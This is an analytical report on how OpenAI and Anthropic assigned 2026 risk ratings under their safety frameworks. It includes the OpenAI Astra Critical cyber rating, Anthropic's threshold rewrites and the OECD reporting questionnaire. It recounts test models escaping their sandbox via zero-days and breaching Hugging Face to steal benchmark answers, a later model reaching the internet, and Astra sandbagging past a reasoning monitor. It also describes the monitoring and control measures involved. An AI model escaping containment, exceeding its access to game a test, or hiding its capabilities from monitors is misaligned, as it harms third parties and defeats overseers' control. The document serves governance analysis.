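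An exaggerated risk rating should be easier to expose than an understated one. A regulator can ask a developer to demonstrate a capability it claims, but a tester can produce evidence for a low rating just by trying less hard. Asking for a demonstration does not work when the developer gives a high rating as a precaution, because it has not claimed that the model has the capability. An outsider who sees only the rating cannot tell whether the developer is being cautious or advertising how capable its model is.

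## OpenAI's Critical cyber rating for Astra

The top tier of OpenAI's scale, Critical, calls for a halt in development, so economic theory predicts that the company will be slow to give a model that rating. It first did so on 1 September 2026, when it rated its model Astra Critical for cybersecurity, and it released Astra two days later. In July, critics had argued that other OpenAI models already met the definition of Critical, after those models broke into another company's servers during a test.

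### The scale and the people who apply it

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary document now in its second version, covers biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It addresses harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Each category has two thresholds. High is for models that significantly increase the risk from an existing route to such harm, and Critical is for models that could open up a new route.

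In cybersecurity, a model is High if it removes the bottlenecks that limit the scale of attacks. It might automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", or automate the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- With the help of tools, it can find zero-days and write working exploits for them "without human intervention". The exploits must cover "all severity levels" and work against "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about, and an exploit is a working way to use a flaw.)
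- It can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from nothing more than a high-level goal.

For a High model, OpenAI must have security controls during development, safeguards against misuse before release, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use. For a Critical model, it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework gives sample controls for High but none for Critical, so nobody outside the company could have known in advance what would end a halt. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it confirms that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without them, but it must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

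The first edition, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), also had Low and Medium levels. OpenAI removed them in April 2025, saying that they played no part in how it ran the process. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, concedes that any decent model would be at least Medium by then, but argues that the lower levels helped people compare models. Keeping them would not have helped distinguish OpenAI's strongest models in 2026. OpenAI first treated a model as High for cybersecurity that February and gave stronger models the same rating over the following months, so the rating couldn't show how close each one was to Critical.

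A rating starts with automated tests, for which OpenAI sets pass marks in advance. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, which can ask for deeper studies before it judges all the evidence and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or a designee, appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision and may decide without the group. A committee of the board can review the decision and the board can reverse it, but the framework gives no outside body a vote. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, which OpenAI disputes.

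### The July intrusion

That month OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that the models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that it had not released. To measure the models' full capability, the testers made them less likely to refuse and left the usual safeguards off. The models were supposed to have no network access beyond an internal server for installing software packages. They found a zero-day vulnerability in that server's software, Artifactory, and moved through OpenAI's research network to a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and more zero-days to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, and took solutions from its production database.

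The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of AI agents, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November.

Sol's existing High rating did little to prevent this, because the duties attached to that rating mostly concern releases and large-scale internal use. OpenAI was running a capability test and had deliberately removed the safeguards for it. The stronger model had no published rating. OpenAI later described it as a research prototype that was never meant for release, and said the model had been deactivated and encrypted. If OpenAI neither releases a model nor deploys it internally, the framework requires a rating only when the company's own forecasts suggest the model could pose a severe risk during development.

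Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…*, that it looked "awfully like" the unreleased model had met the Critical criteria. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, agreed that this was the plain reading. But he also thought OpenAI could dispute this, because the phrase "all severity levels" might require a deeper class of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker control of an operating system's core. (In February, Johnson had accused OpenAI of skipping safeguards for an earlier model, GPT-5.3-Codex.) OpenAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about the rating and promised a technical report instead.

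The critics' position differed in one respect from that of another online critique a year earlier. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had complained that the High threshold was vague and that the Critical one sounded "extremely high".

### From "cannot rule out" to release

On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that Astra, an upcoming model that was not involved in the intrusion, had performed well enough in preliminary tests that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. It said earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had been rated High. The post did not explain Sol's rating or mention the prototype.

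OpenAI applied a rule-out standard to Astra and acted before it had proof. It isolated test environments more tightly, added protection against model theft and paused Astra work that did not meet the new controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns.

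OpenAI gave more details on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). For two weeks, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also expanded its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every step of its output and pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors.

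OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the final rating on 1 September, along with some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on a public benchmark of writing exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently published flaws, and Astra found and used two zero-days while taking it. In expert-led assessments, Astra took over a computer through a hardened browser when the browser opened a file, and it combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to go from an ordinary account to full control.

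The post declared Astra's safeguards sufficient for release. In tests that tried to trick the model into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for Sol. Its most advanced cyber functions went first to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. OpenAI acknowledged that this would also block some legitimate security work, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. The rest of the model went on general sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, 27 days after the company announced that it couldn't rule out Critical, calls Astra the most capable model it has "ever broadly deployed".

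The system card also rates Astra High for biology and chemistry, and below High for self-improvement. The biological rating depended partly on how OpenAI scored refusals. On a test of practical laboratory knowledge with a pass mark of 80%, Astra scored 63%, or 90% if every refusal counts as correct. OpenAI used the higher score. Astra then exceeded the pass marks on three of OpenAI's four tests at this level, and OpenAI treated the model as High as a precaution. The post of 1 September had no comparable pass mark for Critical cyber capability. OpenAI listed the findings and concluded that together they met the threshold.

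OpenAI also tested whether Astra could hide its capabilities. When testers told it to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When they also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions Astra deliberately got wrong, compared with nearly all for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. This casts some doubt on Astra's lower ratings, but not on the Critical one, because a model can't produce a working exploit by underperforming.

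### Comparing the evidence with the definition

The table compares what OpenAI has published about the July intrusion and about Astra with the wording of the Critical threshold.

| Part of the definition | July intrusion | Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Working zero-day exploits | Yes, in Artifactory and at Hugging Face | Yes, in a browser and an operating system |
| "All severity levels" | Unclear | Includes full control of an operating system |
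| "Many hardened real-world critical systems" | One software product and one company's platform, besides OpenAI's own network | One browser and one operating system described, plus two zero-days from the benchmark |
| "Without human intervention" | Nobody directed the attack on Hugging Face, though testers had asked for advanced hacking | Experts led the assessments, and the post does not specify how much they helped |
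| Or: a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Arguably yes | No separate finding |

The July evidence does not clearly satisfy the first condition. Hugging Face is a real company with real defences, but two compromised targets seem too few to count as "many", and a website for sharing AI models may not be a critical system. Johnson's doubt about severity applies only to this condition.

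The critics have a better case under the second condition, which doesn't contain the words "many" or "all severity levels". The models chose their own target, worked out a route and completed the attack. OpenAI concluded that advanced models could "discover and exploit novel attack paths in real-world systems". It had also described its test environment as highly isolated, which makes it hard to argue that the models faced only poorly defended targets. OpenAI could reply that the test instructions pushed the models towards complex attacks, so they had more than a high-level goal. It could also reply that chaining stolen passwords with unknown flaws is an old strategy, even if the flaws are new. The condition's wording allows both replies, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have made either in public.

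OpenAI was less strict about "many" when it rated Astra. The published evidence describes two kinds of product in detail, a browser and an operating system. If two are enough to count as "many", the word excludes very little, although breaking software that billions of people depend on is more alarming than breaking a package server. The opening summary of the September post is also looser than the definition. It mentions "many well-protected systems" without requiring that they be critical, and it describes a model working without a person "guiding each step", which would allow some human help. The exact definition appears further down, so the summary may just be simplified for a general audience.

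In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet Californian and European legal requirements. It repeats the Critical definition for the top of its three cyber tiers and adds examples. The July intrusion matches several of the Critical examples, such as autonomous exploitation of unknown flaws and attack campaigns that a model directs itself. It also matches examples in the middle tier, which include technical novelty in exploiting flaws and long-running, goal-oriented campaigns.

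But according to the same document, OpenAI has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence. By that standard, the July prototype probably belonged in the Critical tier as a precaution. OpenAI could not rule out Critical for Astra after a few days of preliminary tests. It is hard to see how it could have done so for the prototype, which had just helped to break into Hugging Face, unless fuller testing found weaknesses that OpenAI hasn't published.

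### Who could settle the dispute

The disagreement would narrow if outsiders knew how severe each zero-day was, what instructions the models had, how often a person stepped in, how much of the attack the prototype carried out, and how the prototype scored on the tests that OpenAI later gave Astra. OpenAI holds nearly all of this information because it has the logs and the prototype, and it denies even most of its own researchers access to the prototype.

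Outsiders have some independent evidence, but only because the models left OpenAI's network and attacked another company. Hugging Face has its own server records and began reconstructing the intrusion before OpenAI's staff made contact. The maker of Artifactory knows how serious the flaw in its software was. OpenAI also brought in two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but asked them to assess how the models had behaved, not which tier they belonged in.

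Accounts differ even on who noticed the intrusion. In July OpenAI wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity. According to California's complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it days later. No court has tested the state's allegations. OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). If the case goes ahead, the court could order OpenAI to hand over records.

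Since November, OpenAI has also given assessors from four outside organisations access. That access is limited, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages.

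No log can show how many systems are "many", though. OpenAI wrote the word and is the only one with authority to interpret it.

### How much of the restraint came from the rating

OpenAI's conduct in August is good evidence that a company can place its own model in the top tier even when doing so hurts its business. It delayed a flagship product, spent heavily on monitoring and withheld functions that customers would have paid for. It also interrupted the model's training, which it would not have needed to do if it wanted only publicity. The rating was partly checkable, because OpenAI was reporting the two zero-days from the benchmark to the software's maintainers.

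However, much of the restraint was a response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI says the two-week pause followed the incident and was meant to secure its training systems. It imposed its first restrictions immediately after the incident, before it had any finding about Astra. With the finding of 7 August, OpenAI extended monitoring from training and evaluation to every use of Astra with tools, and put Astra's workloads under the strictest security controls.

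In the autumn, an incident rather than a change of tier again prompted OpenAI to pause work. On 20 September a model in training got past the company's network controls and reached the internet, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*.

OpenAI never stopped all work on Astra. It continued smaller-scale training under stricter controls and restarted the large run on 28 August, four days before it announced the Critical rating. The announcement also declared the safeguards sufficient, so OpenAI never publicly had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, and the duty to halt never visibly applied. On a sympathetic reading, OpenAI prepared the safeguards early, as the framework intends, since it calls for extra safeguards once OpenAI forecasts that a model will reach Critical. But OpenAI also decides when a suspicion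 becomes a rating, and if it waits until the safeguards are ready, the framework may never require an actual halt.

A cautious rating for the July models could have made a large difference, because the kind of monitoring OpenAI adopted for Astra might well have stopped the attack on Hugging Face if it had been in place a month earlier. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI later replayed the recorded intrusion through its new monitoring system, which raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the models escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI ran this test itself, on a system it had built with the incident in mind, so the result may overstate how well the system works.

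### The unfinished revision

In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document "before reaching such a level with any model", meaning Critical, but it did not do so. *Path to Astra* links to the April 2025 edition of the framework, so OpenAI rated its first Critical model under a text with no standard for Critical safeguards. The August and September posts describe many specific measures for Astra, but these don't amount to a general standard that an outsider could apply to the next model.

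OpenAI told reporters on 18 August that it was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It appears not to have published a new edition by early December. (The Model Spec, which OpenAI revised in October, is a different document about how its models should behave.) The evidence therefore does not yet support critics who say that OpenAI rewrote its top tier after reaching it. The definition of Critical is the same as in 2025. OpenAI has interpreted that definition, met the duties with safeguards it chose, and announced that new rules are coming.

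Later posts give some idea of those rules. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Such a duty would apply whatever the model's tier, so it would leave less room for delay in rating it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes safety reviews before a model moves from research to internal use and again before release. It adds that the company's determinations "may be reviewed" with the Safety Advisory Group. Under the 2025 text, the group reviews every covered deployment, so the new phrase could mean a smaller role for it. However, a blog post is weak evidence of what the final rules will require.

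On 1 December, InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported a broader proposal from OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman. They want developers to adopt the same capability limits and to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model exceeds each one. They argue that common standards would keep more careful companies from falling behind, and say that OpenAI's own pause hurt it competitively when it could not tell whether rivals were applying comparable standards. The limits would be based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI has published its models' scores, but it calculated them with internal code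 and outsiders cannot verify them.

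## Anthropic's ratings and its rewritten scale

Anthropic has revised its scale eight times since 2023, and four of the five editions it published between February and July 2026 changed how it defines a threshold. OpenAI, by contrast, rated its first Critical model under a definition it had not changed since 2025. Critics can suspect Anthropic of understating risk, because it raised the threshold for one tier two weeks before rating a model against it, or of overstating risk, because it announced that another model was too dangerous for general release.

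### The safety levels and Claude Opus 4

Anthropic published the first edition of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It defined levels of capability and assigned each a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI.

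The second edition, from October 2024, introduced a rule-out standard, which required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below each capability threshold. This made the policy stricter about inconclusive evidence. The same edition gave Anthropic more freedom in how it collected evidence by dropping several fixed testing rules, such as using 1% of compute for capability elicitation. Anthropic admitted at the time that some of its earlier tests had omitted basic techniques, including letting the model reason step by step.

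A model needed ASL-3 safeguards if it could significantly help people with a basic scientific education to make or use weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic judged that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was well below this threshold, but noticed that the model had improved on tasks related to biological weapons. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company then decided to give its next leading model ASL-3 safeguards before it knew whether the model would need them.

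That model was Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic's *System card* lists the tests behind the rating, including trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, virology tasks, attempts to evade the screening of DNA orders, and specialists' attempts to get dangerous help from it. Opus 4 did better than its predecessor on tasks about acquiring viruses, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model, improved less, and Anthropic did not consider it close to the threshold.

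None of this proved that a novice could build a weapon with Opus 4. Building one takes a long time, and many steps can fail, so a short test covers only part of the work. Anthropic added that determining a model's status takes longer as the model approaches a threshold, and it was still assessing Opus 4 at launch. It could rule out the need for ASL-4 but not ASL-3, so it rated the model ASL-3 as a precaution and reserved the right to reverse the rating.

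The safeguards included separate AI models, called classifiers, that checked what users asked and what Opus 4 answered, and blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons. The classifiers used extra computing power and sometimes blocked legitimate work. Anthropic also tightened its defences against theft of the model. Because the safeguards were ready, the precautionary rating let the company launch Opus 4 without finishing the assessment. The same doubt would have caused much bigger problems for a developer whose safeguards were a year away.

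Earlier that month, Anthropic had also made ASL-3 a little easier to meet by excluding sophisticated insiders from the attackers that the tier's security must withstand. It argued that the weapons threat came mainly from large numbers of users getting around the safeguards, and much less from theft by a few employees. That is plausible, but Anthropic decided both what the tier required and when it applied, and it changed the requirements days before applying the tier.

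### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, replaced the scale of safety levels with a table of four dangers: known types of chemical and biological weapons, new types of such weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research. For each danger, one column describes what Anthropic plans to do and another describes what the whole industry should do. Anthropic promises to do only what is in the first column. For future models, the policy also replaced the old lists of required controls with a recommendation that developers make "a strong argument" that the risk is contained. Anthropic still uses the term ASL as a label for existing safeguards.

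Anthropic also dropped its pledge not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. It now promises to delay if it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It also promises to delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, and to at least match those competitors. Neither promise applies if a close competitor can't make that case. "Highly capable" refers, for now, to the threshold for automated AI research, so a model's ability to help create new biological weapons would not by itself trigger a delay.

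Anthropic's main reason for the rewrite was that the total risk depends on all developers. If one paused while the others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic also found lists of controls for future models too rigid. Yet it credited the old policy with pushing it to develop the better classifiers it needed to comply with ASL-3, which is an argument for keeping firm requirements.

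Critics mainly complain of broken trust. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode later listed it among the actions that made him question what Anthropic stands for. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, also by thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility. In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that freedom gives outsiders no commitment to hold the company to.

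The rewrite also removed the old scale's threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February, Anthropic stated that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but that confidently ruling it out was becoming harder and more subjective than the company would like. Two weeks later, only a much higher threshold for automated research remained. Anthropic kept the related duty in another form by requiring its new Risk Reports, due every three to six months, to cover the danger of sabotage. It also conceded that earlier or more measurable thresholds might be sensible.

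### CB-1, CB-2 and a change of wording

In its 2026 system cards, Anthropic rates models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers helping people with basic technical backgrounds make known types of weapon, and is similar to the old ASL-3 threshold. CB-2 covers new types, and Anthropic revised its definition on 26 May. The table compares the February wording with the wording in the July edition of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

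| Part of CB-2 | February 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| How much help | "Significantly help" | Replace one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, from designing the weapon to deploying it |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

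The new wording requires less harm but much more capability. A model that halves a specialist's workload helps significantly but doesn't replace the specialist. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that Anthropic called the change a clarification, not a substantive revision. The new definition is easier to test against, because testers can compare a team that has the model with a team that has the specialist, whereas "significantly" had no agreed meaning.

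Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April, drew on both a trial and specialists' judgments. In the trial, people who wrote virology protocols with the model's help averaged 4.3 critical failures. People using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6, according to hugobowne's *Claude Mythos Preview*, a summary of the system card, and people with only the internet averaged 11.6, according to another summary, by jc-aiwiki. Specialists who probed the model typically rated its help at 2 out of 4, a "force multiplier", and none gave the top mark. They found that it overcomplicated plans and was poor at telling feasible ideas from infeasible ones. Anthropic concluded that the model probably met CB-1 but not CB-2.

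The trial measured how well people planned, and the specialists' opinions about scientific judgement decided the CB-2 rating. For Claude Opus 4.8, released in late May, Anthropic (2026) relied largely on a comparison with Mythos Preview. It found that the new model did not exceed Mythos Preview's capabilities, so the risk remained low. Such a comparison carries over any mistake in the earlier rating.

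### Mythos 5

On 9 June, two weeks after changing CB-2, Anthropic published its ratings for Claude Mythos 5. It judged the model did not cross the new threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

This finding is very close to the February wording of CB-2, which required that a model could significantly help threat actors. The old threshold also required weapons far worse than COVID-19, so the finding doesn't prove that Mythos 5 would have crossed it. But to justify a lower rating under that wording, Anthropic would have had to argue that the harm would fall short of that scale, because it had already conceded that the model could provide such help.

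There is also evidence that Mythos 5 comes close to the new threshold, which concerns whether a model can substitute for specialists. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the system card, teams of general biologists using the model outperformed teams of specialists in a tabletop exercise. Anthropic could reasonably answer that a tabletop exercise involves no laboratory work, and that these specialists may not have been among the few hundred best in the world.

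Anthropic applied the higher tier to Opus 4 because it couldn't rule that tier out, but kept the lower rating for Mythos 5 despite being unsure. Version 3.0 of the policy requires the company to discuss whether it believes it has crossed a threshold, which is weaker than requiring it to make an affirmative case that it has not. An article on gentic.news argues that gaps in measurement therefore make a "not crossed" rating more likely, and suggests intermediate warning levels.

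However, the same article reports that Anthropic introduced protective measures for both thresholds. A CB-2 rating would have added few firm duties. Anthropic's plan for that tier is to apply ASL-3-strength protections to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to a weapon and share them with policymakers. The industry-wide recommendation is much stricter and would probably require security against well-funded attackers, but Anthropic has not promised to meet it. The rating would mainly have made the company discuss in its next Risk Report whether it met the recommendation.

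The safeguards are therefore better evidence of caution than the rating, and their record is mixed. In August, to stop blocking harmless work, Anthropic cut the number of biology requests blocked on Claude Fable 5, the general-release counterpart of Mythos 5, by about 85%, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). That month's Risk Report disclosed a more serious lapse, which a regulator looking only at the ratings would have missed. For 11 months, the company had run its models without the bioweapon classifiers in 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*).

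In September, Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 the same pair of ratings. It held the CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty" and kept the biological safeguards it had used for Fable 5. That month, CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reported that the company had blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported biological weapons development.

### Has AI doubled the pace of research?

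The threshold for automated research is meant to catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. In February, Anthropic defined it as a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. By July, it had revised the definition twice. A model now crosses the threshold in either of two ways. It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. Or AI progress could accelerate dramatically, which requires that:

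- Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise expect, and at twice the fastest rate sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI
- automation is plausibly a substantial cause of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power
- a continuation of the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration.

Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would require a gain of about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a single year. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve this.

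The July revision settled that AI does not cross the threshold if it only keeps research progress from slowing. Suppose easy discoveries are running out, so that progress without AI would fall to half its former rate, and AI tools keep it level. AI has then doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without it, but the threshold is not crossed because the observed rate has not risen. Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might continue without accelerating. That fits the purpose of the threshold, but a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without ever changing tier.

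The choice of baseline matters just as much. METR estimated in November that Anthropic's models had been improving at 1.9 times the earlier rate. A slightly slower baseline would put that figure above the threshold of 2.

### Staff surveys as evidence

Automated tests could not settle the research rating for Mythos Preview because the model had reached the top of all of them. In one, it made a kind of low-level code run 399 times faster. Anthropic then surveyed 18 of its employees, and only one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher, according to hugobowne's summary. Anthropic also published examples in which the model performed worse than the company's research staff.

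Employees can see how a model performs on unpublished work, which outsiders rarely can. But 18 people are a small sample, and they work for the company whose duties depend on their answers. If they were a random sample of a large workforce, one "yes" in 18 would be consistent with anywhere from almost none to about 27% of staff agreeing.

The system card also included an estimate that Mythos Preview made staff about four times as productive. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* objected that it was unclear what this meant or how far Anthropic endorsed it. On one reading, the model helps the company as much as having its technical staff work four times as many hours. If so, the post argued, powerful AI would be much closer than its author had thought. In an earlier survey about Opus 4.6, 16 employees gave estimates of their own productivity gain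 that ranged from 30% to 700%.

Even a true fourfold gain would not necessarily double the pace of research. Suppose AI makes half of the work four times faster and leaves the other half, such as waiting for experiments to finish, unchanged. A project that took 100 days would take 62.5, so research would be 1.6 times as fast. hugobowne reports in *Section 2* that Anthropic made a similar argument. Anthropic added that it could trace recent gains to human research and that early claims of large contributions by AI had not held up when it investigated them.

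Outside testers gave some support to the low rating. METR and the research group Epoch AI found that the model rediscovered four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, compared with two for Opus 4.6, but judged the quality of ideas poorly. They had little time, so the result is a lower bound. METR had also reviewed the research section of Anthropic's February Risk Report, using non-public material that the company supplied. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps govern Anthropic, has had the power to request such reviews itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi writes that the Trust did not request one for the August report, and thinks it should next time.

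### Mythos Preview and the suspicion of over-rating

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no threshold for cyber risk, the danger the company is best known for. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected partners access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. This decision therefore fell outside the policy's tiers. Anthropic had no published definition of "too dangerous to release" that outsiders could compare with the evidence, and it stated no condition for ending the restriction.

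Sceptics suspected that Anthropic was withholding Mythos Preview for publicity. OpenAI had set a precedent in 2019, when it at first withheld GPT-2, an early text generator that turned out to be harmless. In *Claude Mythos*, thezvi rejected the comparison. He argued that OpenAI had acted on a vague fear, while releasing Mythos Preview could give any paying customer unknown flaws in essentially all major software, including every major operating system and browser.

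Withholding a model costs a company sales, which makes its claim that the model is dangerous more believable, but only if a company with a harmless model would lose money by doing the same. Suppose a delay costs 100 in lost sales and the announcement brings publicity worth 60. A company with a harmless model would lose 40 by pretending that it was dangerous. A company with a dangerous model would also avoid, say, 80 in lawsuits and lost trust, so it would gain 40 by waiting. Only the second company would wait. If the publicity were worth 120, both companies would wait, so the delay would not be evidence that a model was dangerous.

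Amodei has said that Anthropic had models of this class in February but did not release them generally until June, and that it probably gave up much of a several-month lead. That would be a large sacrifice, though outsiders have only his estimate of it. thezvi doubts that the company's sacrifices were schemes, but thinks that other considerations forced several of them. If Anthropic could not have served the model to everyone anyway, it gave up less by waiting than it appears.

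Working exploits are stronger evidence, because the software's maker can confirm each flaw and fix it. Partners acted on Anthropic's claims, and Amodei says that many companies secured their systems before such models became widely available. UK AISI tested the model independently, and the US government also took the claims seriously, in dealings that later included the suspension of Fable 5. These reactions show that governments and partners believed Anthropic, which is weaker evidence than a confirmed flaw. The claim became more plausible in July, when OpenAI's models used unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, showing that a leading developer could build models with this kind of ability that year.

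Publicity can still have influenced how Anthropic presented a real danger. A regulator could ask for a random sample of the claimed flaws, have someone else reproduce them, and check how many affect well-defended systems and how much human help the model needed. It could also check whether the company keeps its precautions when they hurt its business and the attention has passed. Anthropic's biological safeguards meet that test better than the April announcement does, since Amodei says that they frustrate biologists and that competitors win customers by advertising looser safeguards.

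## Voluntary questionnaires, published reports and shared scales

OpenAI and Anthropic report their ratings in different formats and on different scales. A regulator that wants to compare the two, or to learn about a developer that publishes less, needs every company to answer the same questions. Governments, researchers and the industry have all tried to get companies to do this without a law.

### The OECD questionnaire

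In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI, after talks known as the Hiroshima Process. In February 2025 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, launched a questionnaire for companies to report how they follow the code.

The first question in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* asked companies to explain in free text how they define or classify AI risks, "such as unreasonable risks". The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, in use since 2026, replaced the free-text answer with a checklist. One option is for companies that have set capability thresholds beyond which they require extra safeguards. A follow-up question asks how the company decides when a severe risk becomes "unreasonable",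 and a company without formal thresholds may describe its policies or decision criteria instead. Companies must also explain who can approve a model's release and what evidence that person needs.

These questions are about the company, so developers don't have to state the tier of a particular model. The OECD published OpenAI's second report on 2 October 2026, a month after OpenAI had rated Astra Critical. OpenAI could mention that rating in its answers on risk but didn't have to. Companies with very different policies can also tick the same box. OpenAI and Anthropic can both tick the option for capability thresholds, although OpenAI's top cyber tier calls for a halt in development and Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold.

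The answers to the first version were hard to compare. *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 of them for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology. Thirteen companies described company-wide practices, ten mixed these with details of specific models, and one concentrated on its models. Few gave figures such as error rates, and most didn't separate what they already did from what they planned. The leading developers were not the most forthcoming. Anthropic's report was 10 pages long, OpenAI's was 30 and Microsoft's was 60, according to Bogen and colleagues' list of submissions. Some developers mainly linked to their own frameworks and system cards, which they can change after submitting the report.

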